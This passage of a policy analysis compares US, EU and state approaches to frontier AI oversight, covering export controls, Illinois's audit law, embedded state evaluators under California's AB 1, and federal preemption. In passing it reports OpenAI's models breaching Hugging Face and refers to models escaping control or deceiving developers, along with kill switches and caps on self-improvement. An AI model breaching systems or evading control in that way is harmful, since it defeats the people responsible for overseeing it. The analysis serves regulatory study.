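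Conner had made the argument at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that no single step amounted to licensing and that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. But he argued that a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. He also worried that a president could play favorites, by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one.

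The evidence for de facto licensing is good but incomplete. Lutnick wrote of approving Fable 5, and OpenAI waited for permission before its broad launch. But a true licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without a license. No such rule exists, so a developer can still release a model and risk government action afterward. In some ways this is worse for the developer, because a license would also protect it. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch, but that did not prevent the order three days after it.

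### Larkfield and the federal government

The early-access framework might not cover Lark 5. The executive order's test measures hacking ability, and Lark 5's known danger is biological. The government would have no reason under the framework to ask for access unless the model is also very good at hacking or the unpublished framework covers more than the order does.

Commerce's export powers are broader. Just Security, a site on national security law, says the 2018 act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. A model that helps novices make a biological weapon seems to fit that description better than Fable 5 did. If Larkfield releases Lark 5 on March 15, it could receive a letter from Commerce by March 18 and have to disconnect all its customers that evening.

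It would make no legal difference whether Larkfield had kept, broken or deleted its promise about the filter. But officials can't act on a danger they don't know about. Larkfield would probably get a letter if it admitted in its report that the filter fell short, but it might avoid one by claiming that the filter works. Leaving the decision to federal officials could therefore result in honest companies being punished more often than dishonest ones.

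Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. If Larkfield could verify its users' nationality, it could keep selling Lark 5 to Americans, including one planning an attack. And nothing requires Commerce to send Corrigan the same letter.

### Which system can a developer predict?

| | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer, subject to the Act and the Commission's review | Federal officials |
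| Is the standard public? | The Act and the Code are public | The hacking threshold and the framework are secret |
| Does the company get reasons? | The Commission must give them | The letter to Anthropic gave no details |
| Where can it appeal? | The EU's courts | Mainly to the department that made the decision |
| How fast can the government act? | Probably months | Days |
| What can it block? | Sales in the EU | Use by foreign nationals anywhere, which may in practice mean everyone |

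Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American companies usually have similar protection against federal agencies, but Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from most of it. Anthropic could have applied for a license or asked Commerce to reconsider. In court, it would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the restriction on June 24, but Commerce withdrew the letter six days later. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export bureau told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had needed to.

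A European developer can therefore predict the procedure much better than an American one can, but the result is much harder to predict than the procedure, because terms in the Code such as "acceptable" and "state-of-the-art" are as open to argument as New York's "unreasonable risk".

The American system is faster, which could matter most in an emergency. If a new model were helping criminals shut down hospitals, an evaluation that took months would be nearly useless. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact questions in the NSA's test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But that risk doesn't justify hiding how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees.

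### Would a law reduce officials' discretion?

Supporters of a release standard in law argue that without one, officials will decide for themselves. The events of June support this argument. No statute defined how dangerous a model had to be for Commerce to stop it, so the department used a statute about emerging technologies and then negotiated the terms of Fable's return in private.

However, Commerce did have a statute, the export control act. It lacked a test of whether a model was safe enough to release and a procedure that made officials explain and defend their answer. The procedure may matter more. European officials also have to judge what counts as a serious concern, but they must give reasons that a court can reject. A precise safety standard would restrain officials less if they could apply it in secret and no judge could review the result.

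A new law would also have to address the government's existing powers. If Congress passed a release standard but didn't change the export control act, Commerce could still send the next developer a private letter. A state law would help even less, because California and New York can't limit what federal officials do. Conner therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whichever power it uses. He would still let the president restrict a model temporarily, so the government could act within days and defend its reasons afterward.

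Anthropic wants something similar. On the day it had to cut off customers' access to its best models, it repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

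## Who would check, and against whose standard?

A process grounded in technical facts needs someone to establish them. Under California's SB 53, the developer does this itself. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill introduced in California in December 2026 would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies. How much either arrangement achieves depends on who chooses and pays the people who check, and on whether they compare a developer with its own framework or with a standard set by someone else.

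A fine deters a company only if the company expects the state to discover the violation. If Larkfield, the invented developer, would gain $6.7 million by breaking its promise about Lark 5's filter, a $20 million fine deters it when the state catches one offender in two, but not when it catches one in five. SB 53's $1 million fine for a single violation would not deter Larkfield even if auditors helped the state catch every offender. Auditors could still influence Larkfield, because customers and judges will trust an outsider's finding more than the company's own account.

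### What Illinois will require

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same ten subjects for a framework and the same duty to "comply with" it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028.

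From then on, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer hid a critical safety incident.

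The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial accounting. Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but auditing the safety of frontier models is much newer.

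The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This is much better than voluntary arrangements. For example, when two research groups examined OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, they had to agree not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. In Illinois, however, a developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking.

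The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act allows much the same redactions as SB 53. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

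A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. An audit that finds a breach of the framework therefore gives the attorney general evidence for a case. But the act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, and it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. It also has no penalty for an auditor who certifies a false report, although fraud laws might apply.

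Illinois made it hard for a weaker federal law to replace these audits. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal rules, but only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor could easily check from the test log whether Larkfield's filter had met its limit of 1 successful attack in 100. With a vaguer promise, the auditor could check little more than whether someone had considered the question and recorded an answer.

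Judging whether 1 in 100 is safe enough is much harder. The auditor would have to know who is likely to attack the filter, how many attempts they can make, what the model would tell them and how much risk the public should accept, which isn't a technical question. Illinois doesn't ask its auditors for any of this. Their assessment of internal controls comes closest, because it could criticize Larkfield for letting the chief executive delete a safeguard without anyone else's approval. But that would be a judgment about how Larkfield is run, and Lark 5 could be dangerous even if the company were run well.

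A favorable audit could therefore give false comfort. Most investors understand that an accountant who approves a company's books isn't recommending its shares. But people who hear that an AI developer has passed an independent safety audit may well assume that its models are safe. This mistake would most help companies with vague frameworks, because vague frameworks are the easiest to follow.

Even so, dishonesty is easier to expose in a compliance audit than in a broader judgment, provided that somebody checks the auditor. Two competent auditors who read Larkfield's log should agree on whether it kept its promise, even though experts could disagree about whether the promise was good enough.

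### An experiment with auditors in India

In Illinois, the developer will hire the people who assess it. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order there has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

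Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took all the measurements.

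Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
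- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some plants under the old rules to check how honest the audits there were. Of those audits, 29 percent falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

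Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for readings far above the limit.

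### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Can payment depend on the result? | Plants could arrange this | No, except for a bonus for accuracy | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, 20 percent of readings | The act doesn't require it |

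Illinois improves on Gujarat's old rules by banning payments that depend on the audit's result. That stops a developer from withholding payment over an unfavorable finding, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Because there are few large frontier developers, losing one client could cost an auditor a large share of its income in this field. An auditor could please Larkfield without lying, by deciding that a missed safeguard was not a "material" deviation, or that a company with one serious breach had still "substantially" complied.

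Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so their experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the results, and rechecking achieves less if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Illinois could adopt much of the package with small amendments. The state will already collect fees from large developers to cover the act's administrative costs, so it could collect money for audits the same way and assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms.

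Random assignment would also limit the state's power. An official who picks the auditors could send a lenient one to a favored company and a hostile one to its competitor.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and expect a similar number, but much of an AI audit is reading documents and judging explanations. Repeat checks would work best for tests with clear results, such as whether attacks get past a filter. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant, whereas the Illinois attorney general can seek only a fine under SB 315. Honest audits may therefore do more to inform Illinois about developers than to change their behavior.

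### Standards set by the state

On November 18, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for stronger AI safety laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened four outside experts to advise on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the main proposals, under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check a company's work throughout a model's training, development and release. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

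A baseline standard would let independent testers judge a developer against more than its own framework, but the state would have to decide what the standard requires.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that government agencies set standards through a formal process, which could draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. Companies have shown that they can carry out at least some of these practices, so a standard based on them would be realistic. But a developer that expects its promises to become the legal minimum has another reason to promise little. A state that relied on industry practice alone could also end up with a standard that every company meets but that is too weak.

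Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 prepare for outside testing but don't settle that question. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess the safety of AI systems. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill defined an "advanced safety standard", which suggests that lawmakers wanted these organizations to do more than confirm basic compliance.

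AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, which set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. The bill therefore regulates auditors but, like SB 53, doesn't require an audit of Larkfield.

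### AB 1 and evaluators inside the companies

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which she calls the ASSURE Act. It would rewrite SB 53 and have the state assign outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, to work inside each large developer. The Legislature can start acting on the bill in January 2027.

AB 1 would cover more models than SB 53 does. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which strongly endorses the bill, AB 1 lowers the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure the European Union uses. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A company with a very powerful model but no customers could therefore have to accept an evaluator, although it would escape SB 53's revenue test.

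The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. The lower threshold would make it easier to act on a warning before many people die. It could also spread evaluators' attention over many smaller dangers, unless the bill keeps SB 53's focus on weapons, serious crimes and models that escape control.

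Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and alert an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would expand to cover the losses of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, such as the breach of Hugging Face.

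#### What happens after a bad assessment?

The bill's effect depends heavily on what a developer must do when an assessment finds a serious danger. Bauer-Kahan's summary lists a duty to assess but no rule that a bad result blocks a release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a broader duty to "assess and address" severe threats. If addressing a threat means reducing it to an acceptable level before release, AB 1 would work much like New York's original ban on unreasonable risk, but if writing a plan is enough, the developer could still release the model.

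The state's Office of Emergency Services would also gain the power to issue emergency orders, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan told the magazine that the government would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high", which suggests that it could act before anyone was hurt. Her summary gives narrower examples: containing a critical safety incident or making a company disclose information about one. If the office could act only after an incident, it could do little about a dangerous unreleased model.

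Mowshowitz's outline of AB 1 lists a section on penalties, but neither the outline nor Bauer-Kahan's summary gives the amounts. Even if the bill kept SB 53's low limit on penalties, an emergency order could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

#### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a law with many of the same parts a few weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

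AB 1 and Amodei's outline both include assessments and evaluators with continuing access. The blocking power in Amodei's outline is more clearly preventive, because it applies to training that looks risky, whether or not there has been an incident. The waiting period isn't in Bauer-Kahan's summary, but SB 27, another California bill, would let the state delay the use of new models for AI research. Amodei would have to obey the kind of law he outlines, so his proposal is good evidence that at least one leading developer considers embedded evaluators workable.

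### Would embedded evaluators work?

#### Too few experts

Evaluators need to understand how companies build frontier models and how those models fail, and most people with that knowledge can earn more by working for a developer. Demand for evaluators is also growing quickly. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

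By November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published their Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, one of the writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers had gone to OpenAI. There is nothing improper in these moves, but they suggest that the state, the companies and the outside organizations are competing for the same small group of people.

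A legal requirement would help create the missing profession, because firms will train auditors once they know that customers have to hire them. Illinois has given firms until 2028. AB 1 might need fewer people than it seems, since its heaviest requirements apply to a handful of companies. Five evaluators at each of six developers would make a team of 30. Finding that many excellent people is difficult but possible. Dozens of governments probably couldn't each staff a similar team, so they would do better to share results.

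#### Evaluators who become too friendly

An evaluator who spends every day at Larkfield will get to know its engineers, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job there. Over time the evaluator may come to judge problems the way the company does. An evaluator assigned by the state does not have to worry about losing a client, but would still face these pressures.

Other industries have found partial remedies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants and limits how long each one stays at the same site. California could rotate its evaluators, ban them from joining a developer they recently oversaw, and have a second team repeat some of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The Gujarat results are encouraging because auditors who had cheated or cut corners under one set of rules did better work under another.

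#### Company secrets

Developers worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model's weights. The danger is real, especially if the same evaluator works first at Larkfield and then at its rival Corrigan. But 300 engineers already use Lark 5, and adding a few carefully vetted evaluators would only slightly raise the risk that someone with access is dishonest. Evaluators can also run tests on Larkfield's computers without holding a copy of the weights.

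But developers can use security rules to obstruct an audit. Illinois lets developers ban note-taking, and an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test results with a framework. A better rule would keep the notes on the developer's premises and let the auditor return to them.

#### Cost

Suppose an audit takes 20 specialists ten weeks at $500 an hour. It would cost $4 million, which is 0.1 percent of Larkfield's yearly revenue and 0.8 percent for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Evaluators who stay all year would cost more. Whether the audit is worth the money depends on whether it helps prevent a catastrophe or only produces paperwork.

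The same figures show a weakness in Illinois's law. A developer that refused to hire an auditor could owe at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the next. If an audit costs $4 million, paying the fine is cheaper. A company with something to hide might openly defy the state, though most large companies would not do so just to save a few million dollars.

#### The state's own ability

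Someone in government has to understand what the evaluators report and act on it quickly. California gives much of this work to its Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. If a developer reported that a model had escaped its control, an official might have to decide within hours whether to order it shut down. Ordering a shutdown too readily could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, but hesitating could let it do more damage.

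The emergency agency has experience making urgent decisions with incomplete information, and it could learn the technical side or hire people who know it. AB 1 has a section on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ these experts permanently. Other states could contribute too. If Illinois, New York and California each build a team to examine the same few companies, all three teams will probably be weaker than one they shared.

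### Larkfield with an auditor and with an evaluator

Under the Illinois law, an auditor would probably look at Lark 5 months after its release. If Larkfield waits until mid-May for the filter, the auditor finds that it kept its promise. If Larkfield releases the model on March 15 and admits that the filter fell short, the auditor lists a material deviation that the attorney general already knows about from the company's report.

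The audit would matter most if Larkfield released the model and falsely claimed that the filter worked. The auditor has a right to see the test log, which records 14 successful attacks, so exposing the false claim would no longer depend on an employee coming forward. If Larkfield gave the auditor a doctored log, it would break the ban on misleading statements again. It might try to redact the number of failures from the published report on the grounds that publishing it would endanger public safety, but it would have to explain the redaction, and the attorney general would have good reason to ask what it was hiding. Still, terrorists could have used Lark 5 for most of a year before the auditor saw the log.

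Suppose instead that the chief executive deletes the promise on March 14 and Larkfield publishes the change on time. The auditor compares the release with the new framework and finds no breach. Larkfield can then announce that it passed an independent audit, although its own scientists had concluded in writing that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The auditor could criticize how easy the change was, but Larkfield wouldn't have to act on the criticism.

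AB 1 would move the check to a more useful time. Larkfield spent $400 million on computing to train Lark 5, so it easily counts as a large developer and would have had to assess the model before its 300 engineers began using it. A state-assigned evaluator inside the company could learn of the test results soon after March 1 and tell the state that the filter wasn't ready. If Larkfield then deleted the promise on March 14, the results would stay the same and the state would still know about them.

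If the final law requires developers to reduce a danger before release, Larkfield would have to wait. If it only requires them to assess the danger, the state would need an emergency order to stop the release. An order limited to critical safety incidents would come too late, because Lark 5 has not yet hurt anyone, escaped or deceived its developers.

Corrigan would also have an evaluator if it spends enough on research. Neither company can easily find out how good the other's safeguards are, but the state could learn this from the evaluators at both. If both filters were weak, officials could hold both models back until May, provided the law gave them that power. Neither company would then lose customers to the other by waiting.

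## Do transparency laws lead to stronger rules or take their place?

Just over fourteen months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a modest law, California lawmakers introduced AB 1, a much stricter bill that would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI companies. In New York, by contrast, the governor used the text of SB 53 to replace a stricter bill, and some members of Congress want a federal law that would override both states' laws. It is hard to tell how much of this SB 53 caused, because between its signing and AB 1's introduction, OpenAI's models hacked another company and AI safety became a major public issue.

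### The fear of settling for too little

Some people who want strict rules worry that a transparency law makes a strict law less likely by using up the political will for it. A state that has only a transparency law doesn't prove this, because a strict bill might have failed there anyway.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) comes close to the claim. It argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) had a more specific fear, that Congress would copy SB 53 and then be unable to update it. A transparency law could take the place of stronger rules in at least four ways:

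- Legislators believe they have dealt with the problem and move on to other subjects.
- Other states use the weak law as a model and cut stronger bills down to match it.
- Congress passes a weak law of its own and forbids states to go further, which is called preemption.
- Companies cite the law as proof that they already face enough regulation.

In 2025 many in the industry expected transparency laws to lead to stronger rules. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed SB 53, although it was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed, because they saw it as the start of a slippery slope. If they had expected SB 53 to satisfy the demand for regulation, they would have had a good reason to support it.

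Psychologists have studied a similar question: whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. Legislatures don't behave like individuals, so events since SB 53 are a better guide.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
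| December 2025 | President Trump issues an order against state AI laws. Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act after lawmakers agree to rewrite it |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national framework that would override state laws. Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act |
| June 4 | Two members of Congress release the draft Great American AI Act |
| June 23 | Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, loses a primary for Congress |
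| July 6 | Illinois's audit law is signed by Governor Pritzker |
| July 16–21 | Hugging Face announces a breach, and OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |
| September 18 | Newsom orders state agencies to recommend stronger rules |
| November 18 | California publishes the recommendations |
| December 7 | California lawmakers introduce AB 1 and SB 27 |

### New York copies the weaker law

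In October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) predicted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law might help supporters of New York's RAISE Act, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. The prediction was partly right. Hochul did sign a law, but she insisted on basing it on California's text, so supporters could get little more than California's rules. Supporters won some stronger measures but lost the release ban.

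This is the best evidence that a weak law can take the place of a stronger one. But Hochul might have vetoed the original bill if SB 53 hadn't existed, as Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Suppose that the original RAISE Act would have reduced risk by 100 units, that the rewritten act reduces it by 40, and that a veto would have meant no reduction. If there was a 25 percent chance that Hochul would have signed the original without SB 53 to copy, the expected reduction was 25 units, and SB 53 raised it to 40. If the chance was 60 percent, SB 53 lowered the expected reduction from 60 to 40. On these invented figures, SB 53 did harm in New York only if the original bill would have had a better than 40 percent chance of being signed without it.

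Hochul's reported threat to veto the bill suggests that its chances were poor. But the threat was easier to make because she could offer California's SB 53 as an alternative. Without SB 53, she would have had to choose between leaving New York with no law and negotiating changes one at a time, and some form of the ban might have survived the negotiations.

The move toward transparency began before SB 53 passed. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer found in *The State of State AI Law* that the main frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan all centered on transparency. They attributed this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter bill that had failed. That failure had therefore already made legislators more cautious when SB 53 gave them a finished text to copy.

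MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in California and New York might better withstand federal preemption, since companies complain most about having to follow different rules in each state.

### Congress and the states

Under the U.S. Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws this way before SB 53 existed. In the summer of 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation 99 to 1. Later that year, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Republicans failed to add a ten-year version to the annual defense bill. President Trump then drafted an order to cut federal funding to states with laws like SB 53, which the draft called a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law".

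The campaign against state AI regulation began before SB 53 passed, so the bill cannot have caused it, although it may have strengthened it. Albergotti reported that the White House saw the bill as another reason to block state regulation. The draft order also suggests that keeping a law mild does little to protect it from preemption, because the White House objected even to disclosure requirements.

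Trump issued an executive order in December 2025, but the state laws stayed in force. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic that a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. He was less sure whether Congress could, and expected a court fight if it banned state rules without replacing them, because its power to override states is usually tied to "a comprehensive regulatory scheme".

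If Wiener is right, a weak federal law could be more dangerous to state rules than a simple ban on them. It would give courts a federal scheme to cite and let members of Congress who want some regulation vote for preemption. Weak federal requirements for cigarette warnings similarly overrode stricter state efforts.

#### The federal bills

In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would make the largest developers disclose information about how they train their models. Companies had asked for federal transparency rules so that they could follow one set instead of several, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The White House had just proposed its own framework for overriding state laws. If Congress combined the bill with that framework, it would create the national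 ceiling that ARI feared.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a tougher proposal on June 4. For three years after passage, their draft Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). SB 53 requires no audits, and Illinois requires one a year.

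The draft would therefore set a ceiling above SB 53's requirements, but it could still block stronger state rules. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of the testing and development controls that California lawmakers now want. If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, states could not enforce such controls until July 2030. Thomas Woodside, who co-founded the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group sponsoring AB 1, thinks AI could start improving itself without human help as early as 2027. If he is right, a three-year pause in state lawmaking might cover the years when rules mattered most.

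House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. By December nobody had formally introduced it. But in July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan was among the original cosponsors. So that rules would not differ from state to state, the bill would create federal requirements for assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, disclosing information and undergoing outside audits (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

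Illinois's condition that equivalent federal rules include independent audits would not protect its law from an express override by Congress. When Newsom published California's recommendations in November, he asked Congress to adopt them or at least treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). By early December, Congress had done neither, but it had also not passed a law barring states from going further, so preemption was still only a threat, though a serious one.

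### The campaign against Alex Bores

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a strongly Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent $7.6 million against him.

Six days before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million more. One of the groups, Public First, had received $20 million from Anthropic, but its leader, Brad Carson, said it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations.

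Bores lost to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher (CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026)). Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, so the side with more money did not win.

The attack ads may still discourage other legislators, as Bores warned they would. A sponsor in another district might not have allies with $10 million to spend. The campaign did not stop Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit law 13 days after the primary. But the Illinois House had approved the bill 110 to 0, and punishing 110 legislators is much harder than punishing one well-known sponsor.

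Leading the Future had opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the rewritten one. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Its response to the two bills fits the fear that companies will accept a weak law while fighting anything stronger. Accepting the weaker law did not make the group any friendlier to Bores, who had asked for a stronger one.

### Illinois and California go further

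Illinois started from much the same text as New York and strengthened it by adding yearly outside audits, with almost no opposition in its legislature. California's SB 53 seems to have moved other states toward similar requirements. It provided most of a frontier AI law for Illinois, which had none, and a milder alternative for New York Governor Kathy Hochul to the bill on her desk.

The audits didn't come from SB 53. A Republican in Michigan had proposed them in June 2025, and California's lawmakers had removed them from SB 53 before it passed. ARI noted in November 2025 that Illinois legislators had also introduced a bill with audits. The Illinois law shows that SB 53 didn't stop another state from going further, but it is weaker evidence that SB 53 encouraged Illinois to do so.

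Newsom never treated SB 53 as the end of the matter. ARI quotes him saying that it "does a little, not enough". Yet for almost a year after he signed it, California added no binding safety standard for developers. The change came on September 18, 2026, when Newsom gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend new rules. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he asked them how to:

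- place outside safety evaluators in AI companies
- have someone independent verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires
- make companies report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model
- require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency

The requests on verification and incident reporting were meant to fix problems in SB 53. The kill switch came from SB 1047, so a failed bill can still supply ideas for a later law.

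The agencies also recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement. The state would hold this power in reserve, though some supporters described it as a ban. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the agencies' report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wanted an immediate cap and urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature before he left office in January.

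Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra says that California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest". Wolffe (2026) reported on December 2, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom also planned an order to prepare state agencies for the new rules before the Legislature had passed them.

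#### SB 27

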